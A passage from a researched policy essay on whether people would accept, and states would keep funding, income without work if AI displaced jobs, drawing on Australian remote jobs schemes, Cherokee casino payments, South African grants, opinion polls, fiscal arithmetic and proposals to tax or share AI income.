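The evidence on the scheme partly supports both sides. Using a 2002 national survey, the economist Boyd Hunter found that participants did better than the unemployed on several measures of social life but worse than people with ordinary jobs. However, participants may have been more capable than the unemployed to begin with. Few went on to other jobs, which was the government's main complaint and part of Pearson's. But many remote places had no other jobs, and governments had used the scheme to get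 teaching assistants and rubbish collectors cheaply.

### What replaced the community scheme

Governments closed the scheme in stages from 2005, and the last participants lost their wages in mid-2015. Francis Markham and Nicholas Biddle calculated from census data that the poverty rate among Indigenous people in very remote areas rose from 47% in 2011 to 53% in 2016, while the rate for Indigenous people nationally fell. Mining jobs were also disappearing in those years, but the loss of the scheme's wages very probably contributed to the rise in poverty.

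The replacement from July 2015, the Community Development Program, was work for the dole. Adults without a job had to attend 25 hours of activities a week all year round, and lost money for each day they missed. In its first year officials imposed about 146,000 penalties on some 35,000 people, more than they imposed on the roughly 750,000 job seekers in the rest of the country. The rules made people do something, but left little room for hunting trips, funerals or vehicle breakdowns. In May 2021 the government stopped making attendance compulsory.

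A new Labor government then returned to paying wages. The Remote Australia Employment Service took over on 1 November 2025 to help about 40,000 job seekers in 1,200 communities (DEWR, the federal employment department, *Remote Australia Employment Service*). *New remote jobs program to replace ‘failed’ Work for the Dole scheme* (Brennan, 2025) puts its cost at A$1.9 billion over five years. A companion programme pays community organisations to create jobs with leave and pension contributions (NIAA, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, *Remote jobs*).

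The government first planned 3,000 such jobs by 2027 and in February 2026 raised the target to 6,000 by 2030. Brennan (2026), in *Remote jobs program opens third grant round*, reports that the program had supported 1,700 jobs by then. Guenzler (2026), in *RJED grant round opens to fund 1,300 jobs in remote communities*, notes that this figure includes jobs from an earlier trial, so some were not new. The 1,700 jobs amount to about one for every 24 job seekers, and 6,000 would be one for every seven. A fourth round of grants is open until March 2027. The jobs are better than those the old scheme offered, but far fewer people will get one.

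Aboriginal leaders still disagree about whether jobs are the right aim. Brian Lee, who chairs the Aboriginal corporation of Djarindjin in Western Australia, told companies at a mining and energy conference in November to stop treating Aboriginal employment as the benchmark of economic success (Harley, 2026, *When did we decide a job was the measure?*).

### Casino money in Cherokee, North Carolina

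In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began dividing half of its gambling profits equally among all its members, rich or poor, working or not. It opened a large casino on its land the next year. Around 2000 each adult received about $4,000 a year, in two instalments, and by 2016 about $12,000. The tribe puts children's shares in a fund, which they receive at 18 if they have finished high school, or at 21 otherwise.

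Researchers could measure the effects because they were already studying children in the region when the payments started. In 1993 the psychologist Jane Costello and her colleagues had begun to follow 1,420 children aged 9 to 13, about 350 of them Cherokee. Only the Cherokee families received the payments, and the youngest of their children had more years at home with the extra money than the oldest.

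*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), by the economist Randall Akee with Costello and others, compared the age groups in this way, using the non-Cherokee children as a control group. Parents who received the money worked as much as before. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by the age of 21. It also made children 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents reported getting on better with their children and knowing more about where they were.

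Costello's team had already found in 2003 that children whose families had risen out of poverty showed fewer signs of conduct problems, such as aggression, and soon showed no more than children who had never been poor. Their anxiety and depression did not change. The children who were youngest when the payments began also had fewer psychiatric disorders as young adults, mainly because fewer of them misused alcohol or cannabis. Later research with Akee found that children from the poorer families voted more often as adults. Their parents' voting did not change, whereas Marienthal's villagers had withdrawn from politics.

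There were harms too. Tim Bruckner and colleagues found that more Cherokee died in accidents during the months when large payments arrived, and Akee's team found that children in the poorest families gained more weight.

Other factors may account for some of the gains. The tribe spent half of its casino profits on services such as health care and education, which non-Cherokee neighbours mostly could not use. The fund's rule also gives teenagers a reason to finish school. And Cherokee still had jobs, since the casino was hiring. The payments show that a regular income paid to a whole community need not demoralise it, but they do not show that a community can do without work.

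### Retired people, lottery winners and the unemployed

Marienthal and Cherokee differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for an answer by comparing unemployed people with retired people and lottery winners.

The unemployed do worst. Their satisfaction with life falls further the longer they are out of work, although their day-to-day mood is often much like that of people with jobs. Even in Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a death rate 79% higher that year and 11% higher 20 years later. By contrast, more than 90% of retired Americans are satisfied with their lives, and about 70% go through retirement with little change in wellbeing.

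Most lottery winners keep working. In American and Swedish studies with average prizes ranging from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million, between 85% and 89% did so. They used some of the money to take unpaid leave or shorten their hours. But the winners already had jobs they could keep, and the smaller prizes would not support anyone for life, so the studies are weak evidence about people who have never found work.

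Chan and colleagues attribute these differences partly to choice. Between 20% and 30% of retired people feel they were forced to stop working, and their wellbeing declines much as it does for the unemployed. Ill health often forces people out of work, and it makes them unhappy in any case. Studies that adjust for health still find a gap in wellbeing, but health differences they didn't measure could explain some of it.

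Having something else to do may also help. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week report more satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose than those who don't. But healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so some of this difference would exist anyway.

The most telling evidence suggests that unemployment makes people unhappy partly because others expect them to work. When unemployed Germans reach pension age, they become markedly more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly change. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% once people passed the age of early retirement. They had not chosen to lose their jobs or taken up new activities, but nobody expected them to work any more. The shame of not working may not be the whole explanation, because they could also stop applying for jobs, and a pension is more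 secure than a benefit that officials can withdraw.

The Cherokee payments did so little harm partly because every member gets one, so taking the money does not mark anyone as a failure. Stigma may also explain why young people in Jeppestown accepted pensions for the old but not grants for themselves. In Marienthal people had no choice about stopping work, the relief rules discouraged them from finding much else to do, and most still measured themselves against the jobs they had lost. Australia's work for the dole gave people something to do but no choice about it, and its main visible result was fines.

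Chan and colleagues conclude that if AI displaces large numbers of workers, money alone will be "highly insufficient". They are probably right about adults who want a job and cannot get one. But they left out studies of basic income, and they acknowledge that they did not cover poorer countries with high structural unemployment, where the alternative is often no money at all. They also looked at adults, while in Cherokee the children of the poorest families gained most.

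## Would people accept income without work if few could find any?

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in any country. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, about an eighth of South Africa's, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but the count also leaves out people who were never hired.

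AI's effect on employment is clearest among young workers. An earlier Fortune article (2026) cites a Stanford study that found a 16% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The Yale Budget Lab's measures of disruption across the whole labour market were flat. Both findings can be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 101 of 506 employers had cut jobs or hired fewer people because of AI, but did not establish how many jobs were lost.

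Nearly eight in ten American adults think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, and 57% of the British public expect widespread unemployment. Nobody can yet study how people feel about income without work in an economy where few can find jobs, so any prediction has to rest on evidence from people whose situation was similar in some respects.

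### Does shame fade when the neighbours are out of work too?

The norm that people should work might weaken as jobs disappear, because people who live on state payments are unlikely to look down on others who do the same.

Some evidence from Britain supports this. The economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment did not harm the mental wellbeing of prime-age men where at least 20% of people in their area were also out of work. *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and Lindeboom, 2022) lists several studies with similar results, including one by Nattavudh Powdthavee that used South African data. But Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that unemployment made households in South Africa much less satisfied with their lives.

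One weakness of these comparisons is that people who hate being unemployed may move away from places without jobs, leaving behind those who mind less. A better score on a wellbeing survey may also reflect resignation, which was how most families in Marienthal coped, rather than acceptance. High local unemployment does not protect people's health either. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which losing a job raised the risk of death more where unemployment was high. People who still had jobs sometimes felt worse too, perhaps because they feared losing them.

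The more careful evidence comes from Van de Kraats and colleagues, who followed men aged 50 to 70 in ten European countries and measured depression on a 12-point scale. At 50, men without work scored between 0.74 and 1.43 points worse than other men, depending on the country. The gap shrank as more men of the same age retired, and closed shortly after the normal retirement age. For comparison, being widowed was associated with a difference of 0.69 points.

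Chan and colleagues' finding that depression falls among Europeans who reach early retirement age comes from a later version of this study. *Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025) reports that the improvement grew as more of the men's peers retired, but that unemployed women and people on disability benefits did not improve.

This is good evidence that the shame of not working depends on what others expect, but much weaker evidence that those expectations would change. A man of 63 who stops feeling ashamed may still believe that men of 40 should work, since he has only left the age group the norm applies to. If AI took the jobs of 40-year-olds, they would not be exempt unless people came to think of them differently. Some might feel excused because nobody could blame them for losing their job to a machine.

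### The work norm in South Africa

South Africa is the best evidence that the norm of working for one's income can survive lasting mass unemployment. The young adults who took the strictest view of grants in the 2018 survey had learned this norm from others, even though they had grown up entirely in an economy without enough jobs. Many of their parents had too.

Nobody ran comparable surveys in the 1970s, so the norm may have been stronger then. It also seems to have loosened in one way, since Arthur's respondents in Khayelitsha did not blame jobless people who had stopped looking for work. Poor South Africans may have stopped blaming the unemployed while still wanting jobs.

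According to Van de Kraats and colleagues, people may judge themselves by a work norm, their family and friends may disapprove of them for not working, and the state may impose the norm through rules such as a duty to search for work. Widespread unemployment probably weakens the disapproval, but it does not by itself change the rules.

Money is another reason to prefer a job, since full-time work at the 2025 minimum wage paid about R5,000 a month, more than 13 times the SRD grant.

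### Four differences that could matter

None of the places in the table had both general job loss across a whole country and a payment that people could live on, which is the combination AI might bring.

| Case | Who still had work | Payment | Had the jobless worked before? | What people thought or felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2026 | 56% of those who want it | R370 a month, about 15% of median income per head | Many never had | They want jobs first, but place little blame on people who stop searching |
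| Marienthal, 1931 | Few in the village, most people elsewhere in Austria | About a quarter of normal wages | Nearly all | Many wanted the factory back |
| Otjivero, 2008–09 | About half of people over 15 had some earnings | Two-thirds of the cost of basic food | Many, on farms | They supported a basic income, but saw wages as more legitimate |
| Unemployed European men reaching pension age | Fewer of their peers each year | Much the same income as before | Most | Their depression fell sharply |

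Whether people accept income without work probably depends most on the share of people who still work, especially among those they know. Clark's 20% threshold suggests that the shame of not working could fade in some towns long before most of a country is out of work. But even at South African levels of unemployment, more than half of those who want work have it, so jobless people still regularly see others going to work.

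Chan and colleagues argue that the norm of working could shift radically if everyone lost their work together, but would go on hurting the displaced if AI took some jobs and spared others. Their reasoning is sound, although they infer this from studies of ordinary unemployment. So far the effects of AI look uneven, falling mainly on young people in a few occupations. If job losses stay uneven, an accountant living on state payments next door to a working nurse would still have to explain why he is at home.

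The size of the payment would affect what people miss about work. If it replaced most of a lost wage, anyone who still wanted a job would want it for the companionship, the routine or the respect. Most lottery winners keep working, so many people value these things, but winners live among people who work.

People can hold the norm without ever having had steady work. Young men in Zandspruit who never had it called grant recipients lazy as readily as anyone. If AI keeps young graduates out of their first jobs, their position would be closer to that of Johannesburg's unemployed youth than to that of Marienthal's weavers, who had lost their jobs, although most of the graduates would have better-off parents.

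### What people say about an AI economy

Several polls in 2025 and 2026 asked people about income and jobs in an economy changed by AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which has the widest reach, describes two future societies in which AI does most tasks, one with guaranteed jobs and shorter hours and the other with a guaranteed income and no need to work. In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked Americans what the government should do about jobs lost to AI. Verasight asked about a specific programme in *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026), and Data for Progress asked voters about a tax on AI companies. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn’t Gotten the Memo* (2026) reports a poll by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative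 think tank.

| Question | Sample | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you prefer a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" or a "Guaranteed Income Society"? | 1,041 people online in 64 countries, published 2026 | Jobs 52%, income 39% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Which approach should the government put first to protect Americans from job losses driven by AI? | 6,594 Americans online, March 2026 | Creating good-paying jobs 54%, giving people money 17%, neither 15% | Blue Rose Research |
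| Do you favour a federal job for anyone who wants one, paid for by higher taxes on incomes over $200,000? | 1,000 US adults, March 2026 | Yes 65% | Verasight |
| Do you support a tax on AI companies to fund a basic income? | US voters, July 2026 | Yes 59%, or 74% if it funds job creation | Data for Progress |
| Should adults "who are not disabled" have to work or look for work to get welfare benefits? | Over 2,000 US adults, April 2026 | Yes 75% | Washington Examiner |

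In southern Africa, most people support an income when asked about it alone, but most choose jobs when they have to pick. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) also found support among 3,008 registered American voters for either a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI did the damage they feared.

The size of the lead for jobs depends heavily on the wording. Blue Rose asked people to choose between "good-paying jobs" and enough money for "basic needs", which is hardly an even choice. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, accuses the firm of asking leading questions to help Democrats. That criticism applies most clearly to the campaign videos Blue Rose tested, one of which said that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The American Enterprise Institute's question was about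 welfare and did not mention AI. It applied to an economy with about 4% unemployment, where asking people to look for work makes more sense.

The worldwide sample is also limited, because the Collective Intelligence Project recruited people through an online platform and two-thirds of them were under 35. Jobs still led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but in North America the gap was only about six points. Respondents who were short of money and disliked their jobs were evenly split. Only 27% of all respondents said they had a good job. Perrigo (2026) reports in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* that 40% thought their job was likely to be automated within ten years and 21% thought it should be.

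Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 Americans about a more extreme future, in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. Chan and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 67% thought people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Even among young people and non-voters, fewer than 30% preferred the view that people would be free to pursue their interests. But these respondents were imagining losing something they valued, whereas people in Otjivero strongly supported a basic income after receiving one.

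Support for a basic income also varies by country. In a 2019 Gallup and Northeastern University survey, a slight majority of Americans opposed one for workers displaced by AI, while about three-quarters of people in Britain and Canada favoured it, according to Politico's *Trump may have no choice but to end the trade war*. All three countries had low unemployment, so unemployment cannot explain the difference.

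### Does the reason for the payment matter?

Fouksman's interviewees in Jeppestown liked the idea of a grant more once she described it as their share of the mines. People could make a similar argument about AI wealth, since companies trained their models on what millions of people had written. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked why the benefits of AI should be shared, 46% chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% chose compensation for lost jobs. Only 13% thought people should be paid for the use of their personal data. Compensation for lost jobs was the top reason in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50%, and narrowly the top reason in Europe.

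Americans also like the idea of ownership. In the survey Ramamurti describes, the most popular arrangement was for every citizen to own an equal share of robots and AI systems. But people still preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income, so they did not take ownership to mean that everyone should live on dividends. CSAIP, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 proposals by showing people short arguments for and against each one. Policies on jobs and training then had much more support than income support or ownership schemes (*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, 2026).

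These answers show which reasons people like, but not whether a reason changes their mind. The few relevant experiments are suggestive. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told random groups of American workers how far automation threatened jobs. They believed her, but their views on welfare did not change. In an eight-week field experiment, an AI assistant argued for one side of political questions, including one about a basic income of $1,500 a month for all adults, "whether or not they work". This had little effect on participants' political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

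Recipients may be easier to influence than voters. Catherine Thomas and colleagues gave 565 people in poor parts of Nairobi a cash payment with one of three randomly chosen explanations. People who heard that the money would help them support their community felt less stigma than those who heard that it was meant to relieve poverty, and more of them chose to spend time learning business skills. The payment was very small and nobody stood to lose a job, but the experiment shows that the stated reason for a payment can change how people feel about taking it.

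Nobody seems to have tested whether people's answers change when the same AI payment is described as help for the needy, a citizen's dividend or compensation for lost work. A survey as large as CSAIP's could easily do this by giving each description to a random group. It should also vary the amount, since an editor at The Argument points out that people may think of $15,000 or $50,000 a year when they hear "basic income".

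### Two conditional predictions

If AI leaves most people in a community without work at about the same time, and everyone gets the same payment, the shame of living on it will probably fade within years. The evidence is moderate for individual men, since several studies find that unemployed men suffer less when their peers are also out of work. It is weak for whole societies, because no country has had most of its working-age adults jobless with a decent income. The prediction would look wrong if the gap in distress between unemployed and employed people were as wide in the towns hit hardest by AI as elsewhere, or if the improvement among European men turned out to come from the security of a pension and not from their peers.

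If AI takes a third of the jobs and leaves the rest, people will probably accept payments to the unemployed but go on believing for decades that adults should work, and the unemployed will ask for jobs before cash. The evidence is stronger for this case because South Africa has been in roughly this situation for half a century, though a rich country could pay far more than South Africa's R370 a month. Polls showing that most employed people value jobs add little. Better evidence against the prediction would be young people whom AI keeps out of work coming to prefer a secure income to a guaranteed job, as their South African counterparts have not. The belief that adults should work would then be weakening faster than it did in South Africa.

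## Would states keep paying people whose labour they do not need?

Even if people came to accept an income without work, governments would have to keep funding it for as long as jobs stayed scarce. A government might stop because it lacked the money, or because it no longer had much reason to care about the recipients.

### What it costs to pay everyone

The cost of a payment as a share of GDP is the share of the population who get it multiplied by the average payment as a share of GDP per head. South Africa's grants cost 3.6% of GDP and go to 40% of the population, so the average beneficiary gets about 9% of GDP per head.

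The National Treasury expects GDP of R8,188 billion in 2026/27, and Statistics South Africa's *Population Growth in SA Remains Steady as Fertility Declines* (2026) puts the population at 63.5 million. GDP per person is therefore about R10,750 a month, although households receive much less because GDP includes profits that companies keep and the cost of replacing worn-out machines. The old-age pension is 22% of GDP per person, the child support grant 5% and the SRD grant 3%.

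If South Africa paid everyone a quarter of GDP per head, about R2,690 a month, the Eastern Cape household of five would get R13,450 instead of R3,560. The payments would cost a quarter of GDP, about R2,050 billion a year. All the country's taxes together should bring in R2,127 billion this year, or 26% of GDP. Even if the payments replaced every existing grant, taxes would have to rise to more than 47% of GDP, a higher share than in Denmark, one of the most heavily taxed countries in the world.

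The burden would be lighter than it sounds, because many people would get back some or all of the tax they paid for the scheme. Someone on the average income who paid a 25% tax for it would pay R2,690 and receive the same amount. But the state would still have to collect the whole sum, and South Africa has few people to collect it from. Nearly half of its personal income tax comes from the 7.7% of taxpayers with taxable incomes above R1 million a year.

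South African campaigners ask for much less than this. BusinessTech's *Big announcement about basic income grant for South Africa* reports a Treasury warning that a permanent Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant could cost R171 billion a year by 2032/33 if more people claimed it and the amount approached the food poverty line. The Institute for Economic Justice (2021) estimated that in 2024/25 a social security tax of 1.5% to 3% of income could raise R71 billion, a tax on a quarter of the rent from natural resources R38 billion, and removing some tax relief on pension contributions R23 billion. Together, these would cover about three-quarters of the Treasury's figure.

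Economists disagree about what larger grants would do to the economy. A model published by Stellenbosch University tests a grant of R840 a month for 33 million people, which would cost R333 billion a year. It predicts that personal income tax would have to roughly double and that nearly a million jobs would disappear, because higher taxes would reduce private spending by more than the grants added. A report covered by the Mail & Guardian puts the cost of a universal grant of R1,268 a month at about 10% of GDP, but forecasts that recipients' spending would stimulate some growth. Iran's payments after 2010 were comparable in scale to the smaller of these grants, but the government funded them mainly by raising fuel prices, not taxes, so they are a poor test of either forecast. Both forecasts depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions.

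### When wages no longer pay the taxes

Personal income tax, which comes mostly from salaries, provides 40% of South Africa's tax revenue. VAT provides 25% and company tax 17%. The top 7.7% of taxpayers pay roughly R400 billion in income tax, which is more than all the grants cost. Many of them are managers, lawyers, accountants and engineers, whose office work AI can increasingly do. South Africa could therefore lose the money for its grants even if AI replaced only a small part of its workforce.

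Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of GDP that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable earnings shrink when the tax rate rises. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40% of GDP, a labour tax can raise at most 46% of GDP. If capital gets 80%, the limit is 18%. At the same ε, no tax on wages could pay everyone a quarter of GDP per head once wages fall below about 29% of GDP.

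The state would then have to tax profits, including AI rent, which is the income that owners of AI earn because few others can supply AI. South Africa's company tax brings in 4.4% of GDP at a standard rate of 27%, so taxable company profit is now about a sixth of GDP. The table shows the tax rate on profit needed to pay everyone R2,690 a month. Schools, hospitals and debt interest would need further taxes.

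| Situation | Profit and AI rent the state can tax, as a share of GDP | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits as they are now | 16% | More than 100%, so impossible |
| Half of GDP is taxable profit | 50% | 50% |
| AI raises taxable profit to 80% of GDP | 80% | 31% |
| The same, but half of the profit escapes abroad | 40% | 63% |
| The same, but the economy has doubled and the payment has only kept up with prices | 40% | 31% |

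AI could therefore make a generous payment affordable, provided that the profits stay where the state can tax them. But growth reduces the payment's cost as a share of GDP only if the payment grows more slowly than the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and recommends that governments tie it to capital income. In that case, its cost as a share of GDP would not fall.

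### The argument about lost bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their people largely because they needed them. Governments needed citizens to pay taxes, so they had reason to educate them and keep them productive. They also needed soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd or let a hated government fall. AI could supply the tax revenue, watch the population and operate the weapons. It could also help write and apply laws, until ordinary people could hardly follow or challenge them. Elections might continue, but governments would risk less by ignoring voters.

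Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a harsher version of this argument in their essay series The Intelligence Curse. They say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. AI would remove the first reason and weaken the second. Drago and Laine compare AI with oil, but expect its effect on rulers to be worse because oil runs out and its owners still need people to run the country.

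Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on their people when they fear for their own survival. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression later. But Oman's sultan went on building clinics and schools for decades after his army had defeated a rebellion in the south, so such spending can continue after the threat has ended.

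In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in how their country is run. Continued payments would therefore be poor evidence that recipients still have power. Drago and Laine doubt that such an arrangement would last, because greed and competition between states continue even after a country becomes rich. Both arguments are about incentives, which Drago and Laine accept that institutions and culture can resist for a long time.

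### People the economy did not need

Since the mid-1970s, South Africa has had millions of people whose labour employers did not want. They have paid little tax apart from VAT, and the army has not needed them. If states provided only for people they needed, these people would probably have received almost nothing.

In apartheid South Africa, many people whose labour was not needed got very little from the state. The government called jobless Africans "surplus" and forced them out of the cities and off white-owned farms. The Surplus People Project, a research group, estimated that officials moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983, many of them into the reserves. Once everyone could vote, governments extended child grants to 12.3 million children, courts widened the eligibility rules, and campaigners helped to bring back the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in 2021. The economy's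 need for unskilled workers was no greater in 2010 than in 1980, so votes and courts probably account for much of the change.

But the unemployed had help in winning this. *Rights vs Austerity*, by the Institute for Economic Justice, lists labour organisations, left-wing parties and the social development department among the supporters of a universal income, while the Treasury, conservative economists and international lenders want narrower grants. Unions can strike because their members have jobs, and employed people have their own reason to support grants, because without them they would have to feed more relatives. Strikes by black workers, whose labour the mines and factories needed, also helped win the right to vote. If AI replaced the workers too, the unemployed would lose their strongest allies.

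South Africa's neighbours rely less on taxing their own workers. South Africa's Treasury expects to pay them about R78 billion this year under a customs union, and this money is one of the main sources of revenue for Lesotho and Eswatini. Botswana has relied largely on diamond revenue. All three pay pensions, including Eswatini, where the king does not allow political parties to contest elections. A state can evidently keep paying some people who contribute little to its budget. However, these governments mostly pay the old and offer unemployed adults hardly any income. No state in the region without a large base of local taxpayers has paid able-bodied adults an income without work, and South Africa, which has such a base, pays each of them 3% of GDP per head.

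### Paying to prevent a revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known model of why rich elites share their money. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) summarises it as saying that the elite redistributes exactly as much as it must to prevent a revolution.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which a small elite keeps 60 and everyone else gets 40. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the people with the remaining 50, so they will revolt unless they expect at least 10 more a year. If they could organise a revolt in any year, the elite could prevent it by paying them an extra 10 each year.

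But people can usually organise only in a crisis, perhaps one year in ten, and they know that the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed. Even if the elite handed over its entire 60 in the crisis year, people would average only 46 a year, which is less than the 50 they could get by revolting. The elite therefore has to give them something it cannot easily take back. In the model this is the vote, which lets the majority set taxes every year. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found some support for this in European history, where governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries.

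If AI made revolts hopeless, an elite that ruled without elections would not need to pay people anything. Where people already vote, the elite would first have to rig elections or seize power to stop paying. In Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, a heavily taxed elite may support a coup. A payment that voters win before AI takes most jobs should therefore be safer than one they demand afterwards. Irwin and colleagues also want governments to pass AI taxes while they still have reason to.

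In July 2021 South Africa's government restored the SRD grant days after the riots, then raised it only once in the next five years, much as the model predicts. Ova adds that people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards and get used to the loss within about four to nine years. By this estimate, the danger of revolt from the pandemic would pass between 2024 and 2029, and the government could then end the grant more safely. The four-to-nine-year range is a rough guess because it comes from studies of how quickly people's happiness recovers, not from studies of revolts.

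Fear of revolution also cannot explain all redistribution. The Gini index measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has everything. Ova gives 2019 scores before taxes and benefits of 0.505 for the United States and 0.512 for Finland. After taxes and benefits, the United States scored 0.395 and Finland 0.273. Finns were hardly more likely to revolt than Americans, so their parties, unions and beliefs about fairness must explain much of the gap.

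### Promises that are hard to break

The South African state already pays interest on its debt without fail, though this payment does not depend on anyone's labour. The interest will cost R432 billion this year, about 50% more than all the grants, and bondholders do not have to look for work to receive it. They have contracts that courts will enforce, and the state needs them to lend again next year. Grant recipients have only the law to protect them, and AI would not give them anything like the power lenders have because they can refuse to lend.

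A constitutional right is the closest thing recipients have to a contract. To change South Africa's bill of rights, a government needs the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. But the right to social assistance holds only within the state's available resources, and officials and judges can argue at length about what those are, as in the lawsuit over the SRD grant. A constitution could instead fix the amount by a formula, for example as a share of GDP per head. Treasuries dislike such rules because they cannot cut the payment in a bad year, but this would also protect recipients.

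Governments could also give people shares in an investment fund. Alaska's experience suggests that individuals should own the fund, because legislators have found it easy to spend a common fund's income on other things. Governments can still seize individual accounts, though less easily. Argentina took over its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008, and Hungary did much the same two years later.

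A payment is less likely to be cut if many people get it, including people with money and lawyers. This is the usual argument for paying everyone and recovering the cost from the rich through tax. Wide coverage helps to explain why South African governments have raised the old-age pension every year, since almost every family expects to have a pensioner. But Alaska's dividend has shrunk even though nearly everyone gets it, so wide coverage would work best together with a formula that sets the amount.

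Drago and Laine think institutions alone will not be enough, and want to spread AI widely so that ordinary people can still earn money with it. This would help while people and AI work better together than apart. If AI could do every job more cheaply without people, owning an AI system would bring in an income, as owning shares in a company does, but nobody would need the owner's labour.

### Taxes on AI and shares in it

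Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for sharing AI income. They assume that AI will eventually do nearly all work, and that AI software will then be so plentiful that its owners earn little from it. Hardware, mainly computer chips and robots, would be scarce, so almost all income would go to its owners. The table gives their view of each policy and how it might work in South Africa.

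| Policy | How it works | Once AI does nearly all work | In South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Providers pay a percentage of what they charge | Has almost no effect on inequality | Possible, since the state collects it from sales |
| Tax on capital, chips and robots | The state shares the proceeds as a basic income tied to capital income | Reduces inequality for good | Reaches only machines and profits in the country |
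| Permits to build chips and robots | Companies bid for permits, and the state shares the proceeds | Much like a tax on capital | Raises little without such an industry |
| Tax on consumption | Buyers pay, as with VAT | Helps less | Already provides a quarter of tax revenue |
| Tax on land and energy | Owners or users pay | Helps less | Possible, because land cannot move |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone owns shares that they cannot sell | Reduces inequality for good | Requires shares in foreign companies |

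Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital because it changes who owns the machines. Payments would rise with profits, and owners would have less reason to move their money abroad than under a high tax. People could not sell their shares, because otherwise poor people would sell theirs in a bad month and ownership would become concentrated again.

Growiec and colleagues' prediction that software will earn little is the weakest part of their case, because their model leaves out the degree of competition. The prediction would hold if many companies competed to sell AI. If two or three companies controlled the best systems, they could keep charging high prices, and a tax on AI use would raise money for much longer.

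Irwin and colleagues favour the tax on AI use, which they call a token tax. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text a few letters long. With a 10% tax, the provider would owe the state 10 cents on a $1 bill. The cloud companies whose computers run the models would count the tokens, which would make cheating harder. The state would collect the tax where people use the AI, even if the provider kept its profits in a tax haven.

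They would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its call centre staff with AI would then pay no tax on the tokens, and the state would lose the tax it used to collect on the staff's wages. The exemption makes sense in an ordinary sales tax, but here it would leave much of the AI that replaces workers untaxed.

Drago and Laine warn that a state which taxes AI to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. The risk is serious for the United States or China, where taxes might slow companies that the government sees as vital to national power. It matters less in South Africa, which has no leading AI company to drive away.

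### Who pays in countries without AI firms?

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips. If a Johannesburg insurer replaced 1,000 clerks with an American AI system, South Africa would lose the tax on their wages, and part of the money that used to pay them would leave the country. Growiec and colleagues note that income going abroad can make a country look more equal, because its own rich get less of the profit, even though the country is poorer.

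South Africa can tax what its people spend on AI. It has charged VAT on electronic services from foreign suppliers since 2014, so it already has the basic system for collecting such a tax. At 10%, the tax would pay for the present SRD grant only if South Africans spent R360 billion a year on AI, more than 4% of GDP. The suppliers' home governments may also object. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

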